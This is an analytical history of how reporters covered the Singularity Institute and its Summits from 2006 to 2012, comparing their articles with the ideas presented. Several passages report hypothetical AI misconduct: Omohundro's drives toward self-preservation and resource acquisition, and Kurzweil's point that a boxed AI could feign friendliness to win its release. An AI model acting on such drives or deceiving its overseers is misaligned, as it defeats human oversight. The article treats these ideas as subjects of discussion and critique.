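# Press coverage of the Singularity Institute and the Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

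## The institute, its conferences and the ideas reporters had to explain

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit concerned with machines more intelligent than people. It worked under that name from 2000 until January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). From 2006 to 2012 it held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew reporters from local papers, wire services, magazines and radio. "Singularity" roughly means a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. People at the conferences used the word for several theories, and a reporter with only a few hundred words had to pick one or blend them.

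### Founders, money and aims

According to MIRI's own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute. They originally wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to see that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem.

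The institute was never simply a campaign against AI, though a casual reader of the coverage could easily take it for one. Its stated purpose up to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that draws on the institute's tax filings. Karnofsky (2011), who evaluated charities at GiveWell, interviewed the staff and published his notes. They told him that their mission was to see a friendly AI built before an unfriendly one, and that publishing general insights into how to build AI could work against that mission.

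Two publications from 2010 got the institute's founders wrong. *The Intelligent Universe*, a long article in the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve, says Yudkowsky set up the institute with a programmer called Tyler Emerson. MIRI's history does not list Emerson as a founder, and the Timelines chronology says he arrived in March 2004 as executive director. Xconomy's *The Singularity Summit* (2010), a short events notice, says the institute was founded in 2006 by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, and Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. This confuses the institute with the Summit, which the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel founded together that year, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive page for all seven meetings. The error matters more than the one about Emerson because it credits Kurzweil with founding an organisation that had existed for years before he joined it.

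Thiel supplied much of the institute's money. He matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and the staff told Karnofsky that $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had taken in over the past year came from Thiel. The institute spent about $500,000 a year. The Summit made a small profit and brought in donors. After the 2011 meeting, the Singularity Institute (2011) reported that it had raised over $300,000, a third of it from ticket sales and another third from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It then had seven staff.

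### Friendly AI

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans. "Friendly" here does not mean pleasant in manner. An early notice from the institute, which survives as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, uses the drier phrase "goal architectures for benevolence".

The standard illustration, which Maisonneuve gave its readers, is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The goal is worded harmlessly, but it makes no exception for people or anything else they care about. If the machine could rearrange matter at the atomic level, it could turn the atoms in human bodies into paperclips, and a plan that did so would score higher than one that left those atoms alone. A machine with great ability and a goal that omits most of what matters could therefore harm people without hating them.

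Besides writing a better goal, designers would have to make sure the machine kept it, because a machine that improves itself will rewrite its own program. The institute argued informally, by analogy with Gandhi, that a machine would protect its goals. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would turn him into a killer, he would refuse it, because he does not now want people to die. A machine that starts with good goals should likewise avoid changes that would replace them. The same reasoning applies to the paperclip machine, which would avoid any change that lowered the output of paperclips, so the starting goal matters a great deal. The staff did not think the analogy settled the matter. In 2011 they told Karnofsky that one of their main research questions was how a system could keep modifying its own source code while its overall goal stayed constant.

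The Maisonneuve article accuses the institute of inconsistency. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, had chided the article's writer for predicting a superintelligence's behaviour by human standards, yet the institute proposed to give the machine human values, which the writer considered at least as anthropomorphic. The two positions seem consistent. Vassar was rejecting the prediction that any clever machine will turn out humanlike, and the institute would not need to design a machine with humane goals if that prediction were safe. The writer's stronger complaint is that Gandhi would not be the one choosing the values, and that the example leaves open who would.

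### Three theories under one name

Yudkowsky (2007) tried to sort out the vocabulary in a short essay on "three major Singularity schools". For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one. He also presented the material at that year's Summit, the second, so the distinction between the schools was available to reporters from then on.

The accelerating change school, to which he assigned Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in the past, and that this is too little because advances in technology speed up further advances. The strong form of this view is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

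The event horizon idea comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who coined the term "Singularity" in this sense. It holds that humans have always been the most intelligent things on the planet, and that a world containing something more intelligent will differ in kind from any before it. The strong version adds that nobody can predict such a world at all. To predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, a person would have to play at its level, and Vinge's thesis extends this to everything a superhuman mind might do.

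Yudkowsky placed himself in the intelligence explosion school, which goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong form of the claim, this process resembles a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is k, a single improvement leads to kⁿ new ones in the nth round. With k at 0.9, the process fades out after about ten improvements in total. With k at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone yields about 117, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. The strong claim therefore depends on k exceeding 1, which Yudkowsky's essay states as the school's thesis without offering a measurement.

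Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the first smarter-than-human machine to 2099. That would contradict Vinge, who held that no such prediction is possible, and also the intelligence explosion, in which progress after that point outpaces the old curve. Yudkowsky complained of seeing the three meanings "mashed up into Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism, the notion that some nerds expect an unspecified huge event and have made a "geek religion" of it. He imagined a person picking this up from a blog post about a newspaper article.

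The complaint is fair, but the press was not alone in mixing the three theories. Yudkowsky (2006) himself forwarded the release for the first Summit to a mailing list, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. It defines the Singularity as "a hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates over the coming decades", which combines superintelligence, from one school, with acceleration, from another. A public listing for the same meeting, posted by the user michaelroyames (2006), uses the event horizon instead. A journalist preparing for that day could therefore have met all three theories without being told they were distinct. Later articles show the result. *Machine Intelligence*, Myers's (2009) Forbes report on the fourth Summit, describes technology progressing so rapidly that machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence". The Maisonneuve article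 moves from Kurzweil's exponential curve to an intelligence explosion to an event horizon within one paragraph, as if they were steps of a single argument.

### A forecast and a warning

The blend is most misleading when it combines Kurzweil's forecast with Yudkowsky's warning. Kurzweil gave dates. In the 2006 release he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a human judge could not tell their conversation from a person's, and that "by the 2040s our civilization will be billions of times more intelligent". His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the Singularity at 2045. Myers turned the 2029 prediction into a stronger claim, that machines would surpass human intelligence by then.

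Yudkowsky warns, without giving a date, that if someone builds a machine that can improve itself past human level before anyone has solved the problem of its goals, the outcome is likely to be terrible for people.

Kurzweil's forecast and Yudkowsky's warning can each be true without the other. If computers pass the Turing test in 2029, the rest of Kurzweil's schedule holds, and engineers find that harmless goals are easy to specify, then the forecast was right and the warning was mistaken. If technological progress slows and nobody builds a superhuman machine until 2150, but it behaves like the paperclip maker, then Kurzweil was wrong by a century and Yudkowsky was right. The date affects how urgent the warning is, but not whether it is correct. Both claims assume that machines smarter than people are possible. If such machines are impossible, the forecast fails and the warning has nothing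 to apply to.

The sceptics whom reporters quoted can be sorted by which claim they disputed. Myers balanced Kurzweil's optimism with a comment from Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended the Summit. Rabkin called human-comparable AI "really hard" and said that nobody was close to it. That is a relevant objection to the 2029 prediction, but it has no bearing on the claim that an advanced machine with a carelessly chosen goal would be dangerous.

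Yudkowsky and Kurzweil knew they disagreed. According to Maisonneuve, Yudkowsky used to ask Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings whether the Singularity would be good or bad and what anyone could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. That account may be a little unfair to Kurzweil, since by the 2006 Summit his assigned topic included how humans would stay in control. Yudkowsky's topic there was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

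### Kurzweil's two affiliations

Kurzweil did not run the institute, though readers had some excuse for thinking he did. He became an adviser shortly before his 2005 book came out and later joined the board, as Maisonneuve correctly reported. The executive directors and presidents of the period were Emerson, Vassar and, from late 2011, Luke Muehlhauser.

Singularity University was a separate organisation that taught courses on emerging technology at a NASA site in California. Kurzweil co-founded it with Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation and held the title of chancellor. The university and the institute shared the word "Singularity" and a connection to Kurzweil, but had few other ties until the university bought the Summit in December 2012. Joshua Fox, who had helped to publicise the 2008 meeting, welcomed the sale. Timelines quotes him as calling the conference "always off-topic"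 for the institute.

### The seven Summits

The programmes support Fox's account. Of the roughly 150 talks and panels that MIRI lists for the seven meetings, three have "Friendly AI" in the title. Titles are a crude measure, since other talks also touch on the danger, such as Nick Bostrom's in 2006 on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Still, a reporter would have spent most of the weekend hearing about brains, robots, longevity and economics. Kurzweil took part in all seven meetings, and Yudkowsky is on the programme for five.

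Summit ticket prices rose steeply between 2007 and 2011. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, wrote that the organisers had kept the ticket at $50 to attract a large audience, and that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. Tickets cost hundreds of dollars in 2009, and the full price for 2011 was $585, according to a reader who followed the link in *$100 off for Less Wrong*, an announcement by the institute's Helm (2011).

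Several of the attendance figures count seats rather than people. Bailey (2007), who covered the second Summit for the magazine Reason, put attendance at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* For 2009, Myers gave more than 800 and Maisonneuve more than 900. The 2008 figure is the limit Klein (2008) announced in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, and the 2010 figure is the size of the ballroom as the Lifeboat Foundation (2010) described it. Helm dates the 2011 meeting to 15–16 October, as does the official press release, which Wood (2011) copied out in full in *Towards a mind-stretching weekend in New York*.

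| Date | City and venue | Some of the speakers | Attendance or capacity | Full ticket price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford, Memorial Auditorium | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter | about 1,800 seats | free |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco, Palace of Fine Arts | Yudkowsky, Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig | about 600 present | $50 |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose, Montgomery Theater | Kurzweil, Vinge, Justin Rattner | limit of 500 | – |
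| 3–4 October 2009 | New York, 92nd Street Y | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, David Chalmers | 800 to 900 or more present | $498 |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco, Hyatt Regency | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, James Randi | 1,100 seats | – |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York, 92nd Street Y | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Ken Jennings | over 700 expected | $585 |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco, Masonic Center | Kurzweil, Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker | – | – |

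Well-known people spoke at the Summits without necessarily endorsing the institute. Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people had some loose connection with it, often as Summit speakers, but few explicitly backed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

The journalism consisted of conference reports, long features and commentary. Conference reports are good evidence of what speakers said in public and how audiences responded, though reporters could learn little about the institute's research from a weekend of talks. Long features, such as TIME's cover story, had space for interviews and background. They are the best evidence of how national editors thought the subject should be presented to people who had never heard of it. Commentary shows what critics objected to, and comparing it with the replies of the people covered shows whether those people had made the claims being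 criticized.

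## Reports from the conferences

The institute existed to make advanced AI safe, but someone could read several years of reports from its conferences and learn very little about that aim. Coverage of it depended partly on the reporter and partly on who spoke that year.

### Previews and a wire story, 2006 and 2007

The San Francisco Chronicle previewed the first Summit in May 2006. The opening paragraphs, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, define the Singularity as the point when an intelligence produced by technology can rapidly improve its own programming, and so becomes too powerful for people to predict. This definition combines two of Yudkowsky's three schools, but sensibly, because it treats self-improvement as the cause and unpredictability as the result. Yudkowsky told the paper that the outcome could be "very, very good if we get it right" but "very, very bad if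 we get it wrong". The quotation describes the stakes fairly but doesn't explain what could go wrong.

The Chronicle accurately called the institute a co-sponsor. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* had described the institute as the main force behind the event, and Emerson wrote in to say that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was the organiser. Some of the early coverage was not independent. The reports listed in *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a science blog post, include a series by Kurzweil's publicist.

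The paper also previewed the second Summit. In *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, Abate (2007) defined the Singularity as the day when machines can reprogram themselves, and asked whether they would resemble the kindly android of "Star Trek" or the killers of the film "I, Robot". Thiel told him that people can use any invention for good or evil, and gave the example of an Orwellian state. Friendly AI was meant to address a different danger from this kind of misuse by people. Emerson could have explained the difference, but before he could discuss safety he had to answer Abate's question about why anyone should take AI seriously after its promoters had oversold it for so long. He talked about search engines, Deep Blue and a self-driving Volkswagen.

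The Associated Press covered the same meeting in a wire story, *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007). It opens with a description of the centre of a black hole, where "the laws of physics no longer make sense", then turns to self-programming computers and brain implants. The fourth paragraph quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on how hard it will become to tell "who is us and who is them". Just before that, a single sentence reports that AI researchers at the Summit wanted ethical guidelines to ensure that these advances help people. "Ethical guidelines" suggests a code of conduct for engineers, whereas the institute thought it faced an unsolved technical problem. A blogger who reproduced those paragraphs titled the post *I think I saw this movie* (2007) and added a joke about squashing a robot in a machine press.

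### Ronald Bailey's report for Reason

Bailey covered the same weekend and conveyed far more of it. He stated the institute's aim in his second paragraph, let Yudkowsky explain the three schools, and assigned Kurzweil and Good to the right ones. He also reported a thought experiment in which a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could do a year's thinking in roughly 31 seconds. But he understated the disagreement between the schools, writing that they "vary on details", whereas Yudkowsky argues in his essay that their strong versions contradict each other.

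Bailey also reported the views of doubters. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century. Growth at that rate is exponential and doubles output about every 44 years, but the rate itself is not rising, so it does not support the idea that progress in general is speeding up. Norvig made the same point about life expectancy.

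Bailey also included among the doubts Norvig's story about a 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The novel is set 1,500 years in the future, but people in it can store only a few billion pages and search them one user at a time. Google had passed that within about 20 years. The example seems to support Kurzweil, whose core claim is that people expect too little change, because Clarke's forecast failed by being too cautious.

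Kurzweil replied that his projections mostly concern information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later. Bailey thought this an excellent point, and it is a reasonable reply to Norvig's figures. But if only information technology accelerates, Kurzweil still has to show that medicine and the rest of life will accelerate too.

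The talk nearest to the institute's concern came from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that a self-improving AI would come to act like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, always choosing whatever scores highest on its utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes that encodes its goal. Such a machine would have four drives:

- Efficiency would lead it to get more from its resources, for example through nanotechnology.
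- Self-preservation would lead it to protect its utility function, by keeping redundant copies and forming alliances for mutual defence.
- Acquisition would lead it to seek more resources, which could put it in competition with people.
- Creativity would lead it to look for new ways of satisfying its goal.

The list is alarming because none of its four items depends on a hostile goal. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would prove more of them if it had more computers and nobody switched it off. Bailey did not explain this step, but he correctly concluded from the list that a relentless maximiser might well be unfriendly to people.

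Omohundro's remedy was to teach machines the highest human values, such as love and beauty. Yudkowsky asked the audience what values the ancient Greeks would have taught their machines. Bailey inferred that those machines would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. Maisonneuve later accused the institute of leaving open whose values the machine should get, but Yudkowsky had already raised a similar problem in public. J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, thought fixed rules would fail because a clever machine could rewrite them, and proposed giving it something like a conscience.

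At the end of his report, Bailey considered giving up the technology, and also a proposal by James Hughes, a transhumanist, that only governments should own dangerous AIs. Bailey distrusted governments, and he doubted that anyone could permanently stop people from building such machines in secret. If no one could, he concluded, everyone should "support the Singularity Institute's efforts to create friendly AI first". He assumed, without arguing for either, that Friendly AI was possible and that a small nonprofit had some real chance of building it first. He also did not challenge a prediction by the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss that AIs would "almost certainly" arrive within ten years. His report is still the best of the early ones, because it contains most of the material a reader would need to reject his conclusion.

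### San Jose, 2008

*Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a notice for the third meeting, describes the earlier ones as "media successes" that had not been fundraising successes. Press coverage of a summit did not always bring attention to the institute. Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, reported on the San Jose summit for the Guardian without mentioning the institute, Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. This was partly because of the programme. Yudkowsky was not on it that year, and Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, spoke about his own software for general intelligence. According to Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, Goertzel's talk covered the software's early uses, which included teaching virtual dogs to dance.

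Grossman defined the Singularity as the moment when machines overtake people in intelligence and begin improving themselves at a near-vertical rate. She explained it with Kurzweil's favourite example, the human genome project. After seven years, scientists had sequenced 1 percent of the genome, and at a constant pace they would have needed centuries more. But 1 percent is about seven doublings away from 100, so a project that doubles its output every year finishes in about seven more years, roughly on schedule. Kurzweil expected the gap between machine and human intelligence to close in the same way. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, gave him qualified support. He said that in one sense Moore's law had "ended last year", because the old transistor design had reached its limit, but that Intel had reinvented the transistor with new materials.

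Grossman contrasted this with the view of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called the Singularity "nonsense", but she quoted no argument from him. Her own objection was that belief in the Singularity might be unfalsifiable. That seems too strong, because her article gives dates for the predictions. Vinge said 2030 and Kurzweil 2045, so both can be proved wrong, though only after a long wait.

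David Wood, who attended and came away impressed, also wrote an account, which helps show what Grossman chose to include. Grossman was more careful about the work of Dharmendra Modha of IBM. Wood wrote that Modha's laboratory had simulated "an entire rat brain", whereas Grossman reported that Modha did not claim to have made a rat brain and included his caveat that any simulation is "a kind of 'cartoon'". Wood is the better source on the science writer John Horgan. Grossman reported one question that Horgan put to Kurzweil, about whether the brain's code would run on other hardware. Wood recorded Horgan's main argument, a list of fields in which progress had been flat, including nuclear fusion, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. He also recorded Kurzweil's reply that a field speeds up once it becomes an information science, as medicine was starting to do. Grossman's report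 in the Guardian left out this exchange, which was the most substantial disagreement of the day.

### New York, 2009

Enough reporters covered the fourth Summit that their accounts can be compared. Anna Salamon, a fellow of the institute, opened the meeting with a talk on its central worry. According to Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, again by Bailey, she explained that a smarter intelligence might get rid of people because their matter "is not optimally arranged to achieve their goals". The blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, described the talk as "a fairly standard 'promise and peril' opening speech". He gave it two sentences, which did not mention her argument, and admitted that he had been struggling with his equipment at the time.

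Bailey reported that the philosopher David Chalmers suggested starting a self-improving AI inside a leak-proof computing environment and letting it out only if it proved nice. Kurzweil objected that nobody could check this without looking inside, which would make the machine aware of its observers. Being much smarter, it could then pretend to be friendly until they released it. Salamon added that nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had begun. If Kurzweil and Salamon are right, the designers have to get the machine's goals right before they switch it on, which is the institute's case for working on Friendly AI early. Kurzweil supplied half of that case, although most reporters cast him purely as an optimist.

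Bailey also watched Thiel ask the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most. He estimated that 5 percent chose robots killing everyone and 30 percent chose the Singularity taking too long. His figures add up to 110 percent, so either they are rough or some people voted twice. Even so, few people at the conference appear to have chosen the institute's main fear.

Yudkowsky spoke that weekend on "Cognitive biases and giant risks", according to the programme reproduced with Orban (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*. Neither Bailey nor Myers, who wrote for Forbes, mentioned him. Myers came closest to describing the institute's worry when she quoted Vassar's remark that humans after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish", but the remark gives no reason to expect harm. In a blog post for National Review, John Derbyshire left out both Yudkowsky and the safety aim, and called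 Kurzweil the star performer.

The reporters largely agree on the mood of the room. Myers heard "wild applause" for Kurzweil, and the blogger at The New Atlantis (2009) noted great applause and a failed attempt at a standing ovation. Several writers also praised Chalmers. They were more critical of the content. The New Atlantis blogger complained in his summary of the first day that the talks were too short to give more than an overview, yet more detailed than the audience could absorb. He called a talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber "mostly bunk" without giving a reason. His magazine's closing post, quoted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), concluded that the Summit belonged to a movement rather than a science, and would work better as a seminar with real discussion.

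After the conference, the science journalist Carl Zimmer checked the speakers' claims with outside scientists and against the record. He reported the results in *Can You Live Forever?*, a chapter that Scientific American published from his 2010 e-book. He found that Kurzweil had a good record on computers, having predicted in 1990 that a machine would be world chess champion by 1998, but a poor one on medicine. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that bioengineered treatments would have greatly reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, and they had not.

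Zimmer's explanation was that scientific understanding does not keep pace with the power of the tools. Researchers had sequenced the genomes of 4,087 flu viruses by October 2009, but New Yorkers facing swine flu that autumn could only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. This answers the genome example better than anything in the Guardian, because it accepts Kurzweil's curve but denies that cures follow from it. It also weakens the answer Kurzweil had given Horgan a year earlier. Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, told Zimmer that uploading a mind to a computer was "not going to happen", but that machines with humanlike cognition were only a matter of time.

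Zimmer was less reliable on the institute. He called Kurzweil its director, implying that Kurzweil ran it, and did not mention Friendly AI. His account of the danger came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a sceptic about near-term AI, who worried that people might build a machine able to expand its own intelligence without their help. Marcus wanted planning to start however far off such a machine was. Zimmer's readers therefore got a warning close to the institute's, but were not told that the institute, which hosted the conference, had been working on the problem for years.

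### From 2010 to 2012

*Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), the organisers' press release for the next meeting, led with enhancing human intelligence. Vassar was more dramatic at a reception in an apartment borrowed from Thiel, where he told the reporter for The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* that there were two competing scenarios, one in which robots would kill you and everyone you love and one in which you would live forever. The reporter noticed "a hint of mischief". Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* opened with the line but didn't mention the mischief.

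Vassar was making much the same claim that Yudkowsky had made to the Chronicle four years earlier, but his wording weakens it. He leaves out the possibility that nobody alive today will see such a machine. "Killed by robots" also suggests machines that hate people, when the institute's main point was that machines could kill people without hating them.

The Independent printed a serious objection from Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London, who said he was interested in the Singularity but was not a singularitarian. He thought AI was "so far away from anything being dangerous or sentient" that researchers had to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers. The institute could accept that AI was far from dangerous and still want to start early. His point about analysis is harder to answer, because an early start may achieve little if nobody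 can study the safety of a machine until they know roughly how it will work. The reporter countered him only with Goertzel, who would not have been shocked by a Singularity in 2015 or amazed by a delay until 2100. That wide range of dates does not address Hassabis's point about analysis.

Eight short profiles accompanied the article, including those of Hassabis, a robot maker and a campaigner against smallpox. Hassabis said in his profile that he wanted to create "an interdisciplinary lab" of computer scientists and neuroscientists. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind later that year.

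By 2011 reporters still disagreed about where the idea of the Singularity came from, largely because they counted different things as its beginning. PhysOrg's report on that year's meeting, *The future cometh* (2011), traces it to Vinge's 1981 novel "True Names" and a later essay. Bailey had dated it to the 1970s, Zimmer had started with Vinge's 1993 essay, and the Independent had gone back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s.

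The Verge covered the last Summit, in 2012, when a two-day pass cost $795. The article's opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, describes Julia Galef of the Center for Applied Rationality showing a still of a dying android from "Blade Runner" and telling the audience that people are survival machines built by their DNA. The reporter was struck that a crowd who worked with data and proof kept turning to questions about the meaning of life. He also thought the institute appealed to fear when it asked for support.

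Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist, described friendly AI more clearly in Mic's *Human Immortality*. He quoted Muehlhauser, the institute's director, as saying that the key to saving the world was new mathematics for friendly AI. Azhar wrote that Muehlhauser "admitted" that advanced AI was unlikely to suit humanity's goals, as though this weakened his position, when it was the reason the institute existed. Muehlhauser's view also conflicts with the start of the article, where the speakers collectively promise a future without death or poverty.

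Azhar did better with Kurzweil, who had argued that health, wealth and happiness would go on rising after the Singularity. Azhar asked how anyone could know this if the Singularity is a break beyond which nobody can see. He had independently found the conflict between Kurzweil's forecast and Vinge's event horizon that Yudkowsky had described in 2007. At the party that evening he asked Kurzweil whether the trends would continue. "They will," Kurzweil said, and he confirmed that this was a prediction. Kurzweil could have replied that his Singularity is a steep part of the curve, not a break in it, so the problem arises only on Vinge's definition. Azhar's report does not give Kurzweil's grounds for the prediction.

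## Long features in the New York Times, on NPR and in TIME

Unlike conference reporters, who had to work with what speakers said over a weekend, feature writers could choose whom to interview, and most chose Kurzweil. The New York Times ran three substantial articles on the subject between May 2009 and June 2010. Only one sentence in the three articles is about Friendly AI, and it is also the only one that names Yudkowsky or the institute.

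### Two articles by John Markoff

In *The Coming Superbrain*, the technology reporter John Markoff (2009) used the release of the film "Terminator Salvation" to ask whether computers would overtake people, and how soon. He gave several paragraphs to Kurzweil, whom he called "a one-man marketing machine for the concept of post-humanism", and reported that some engineers in Silicon Valley regarded Kurzweil's ideas as a new religion.

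Markoff introduces Yudkowsky late in the article, right after Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who expected the dispute over whether to build superhuman machines to end in a global war. He wrote that Yudkowsky, "concerned about the same potential outcome", had proposed an engineering discipline to keep future machines "our servants or equals rather than our masters". Markoff was right to call it engineering, which the Associated Press had missed when it wrote of "ethical guidelines". But he misdescribed the danger, because Yudkowsky feared what a machine would do if its designers got its goals wrong, not a war between people over the machines.

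Markoff then reassured readers that this generation probably did not need to "rush to the barricades", because AI researchers had often missed their deadlines. In 1964 the founders of Stanford's AI laboratory told the Pentagon that a thinking machine would take about a decade, and twenty years later a group of AI start-ups collapsed. These failures are good evidence against confident dates like Kurzweil's, but Yudkowsky gave no date in his warning.

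Markoff's second article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, ran on the front page of the New York Times in July 2009. It reports on a private meeting that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, held at Asilomar in California that February. The newspaper dated the meeting to 25 February, but AAAI's page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, gives 21–22 February.

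The article mentions Kurzweil and Singularity University but not the institute, Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. Its headline is misleading, since the researchers "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. They worried more about robots that kill without human control, criminals who imitate voices, lost jobs and the mining of personal data. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University went into the meeting thinking that Kurzweil's predictions were far off, and came out wanting to speak up, particularly about personal data. Most of the harms that worried the researchers would come from people using AI to do harm or from side effects of its ordinary use, and research on how to give a machine good goals would do little about them.

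The omission is still odd, because people who shared the institute's worry helped prompt the meeting. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who organised it, told Markoff that the association would eventually have had to respond to "the rising voice of the technorati" and to people very concerned about intelligent machines. Markoff illustrated the concern with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had written a pessimistic essay nine years earlier, and contrasted him with Kurzweil, an enthusiast. He therefore included someone who feared the technology and someone who welcomed it, but nobody who wanted to build it and thought the safety problem had to be solved first.

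The panel may also have been less united than the article suggests. A computer scientist who knew several of its members complained, in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), that the report read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". The same post recounts a conversation with David McAllester, a respected researcher on the panel, who thought that the Singularity could arrive within a couple of decades and would definitely arrive eventually. His opinion does not overturn the general view of the meeting, but it would have interested readers of the Times.

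### Ashlee Vance at Singularity University

The third article, Vance's *Merely Human?* of June 2010, is the longest, and it also has no sentence on the institute, Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. Vance reported from a nine-day course at Singularity University that cost $15,000. Sergey Brin of Google attended by steering a wheeled robot with his face on its screen. Vance described the Singularity as a time when a superior intelligence dominates and life becomes impossible to predict, though in the next paragraph he predicted that people and machines would then merge so smoothly that death would become a thing of the past.

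Vance knew this was one man's version. He quoted James Hughes, the transhumanist whose proposal for government ownership Bailey had rejected in 2007, as saying that many people thought Kurzweil had "hijacked the Singularity term". Vance added that anyone who encountered the idea in the business world was probably getting Kurzweil's version, but he did not describe any other. He described Thiel as a "Singularity devotee" without mentioning the nonprofit Thiel was funding. He gave the danger from AI one clause, about technologists who fear a "runaway artificial intelligence". It was part of a list of critics that also included environmentalists and religious groups, and the list followed a reference to the Unabomber.

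The sceptics he did quote disputed the pace of progress. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist, had divided the number of important innovations by the world's population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. That rate can fall even while the number of innovations rises, if the population grows faster, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown. William Bainbridge, who evaluated grant proposals at the National Science Foundation, made the better point that he saw no "exponential results from the exponential gains in computing power". Zimmer had reached a similar conclusion about medicine.

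The article is informative as business reporting. More than 1,600 people had applied for 40 places on the university's first graduate programme, and most of the executives on the spring course cared less about living forever than about their next venture. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* noted that the article filled two pages of the business section and called it "fairly respectful". The New Atlantis found it "pretty credulous and uninformative", and the science writer John Horgan called it a puff piece. The charge of credulity is a little harsh, since the reporter quoted Huebner and Bainbridge. The New Atlantis was right, though, to object that the article looked narrowly at Kurzweil and the university.

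Singularity University made a similar complaint. Salim Ismail, its chief executive, replied in *The New York Times explained* (2010) that the article was "factually accurate" but that its narrow focus could lead readers away from the university's main purpose, which was to apply fast-moving technologies to global problems such as clean water, energy and food. He also wrote that a significant part of the curriculum covered risks. He argued that even someone who thought the predicted changes improbable should want a place to study them, because their effects would be so large. The institute could have used that argument for its own work, but Ismail did not mention the institute. He wanted broader coverage of his students' projects, which the article could have included without discussing Friendly AI.

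### Thirty years of the Times, counted

Three articles are too few to show how the Times treated AI in general. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured this over thirty years. Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the paper, also organised the Asilomar meeting.

Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph. The workers rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed, including the concern that people would lose control of powerful AI systems. Fast and Horvitz then grouped the paragraphs by article and year, and adjusted for how much the Times had published.

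Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control grew to more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz observed that the rise in coverage followed both the revival of neural networks and the front-page story on Asilomar, but they did not identify its cause.

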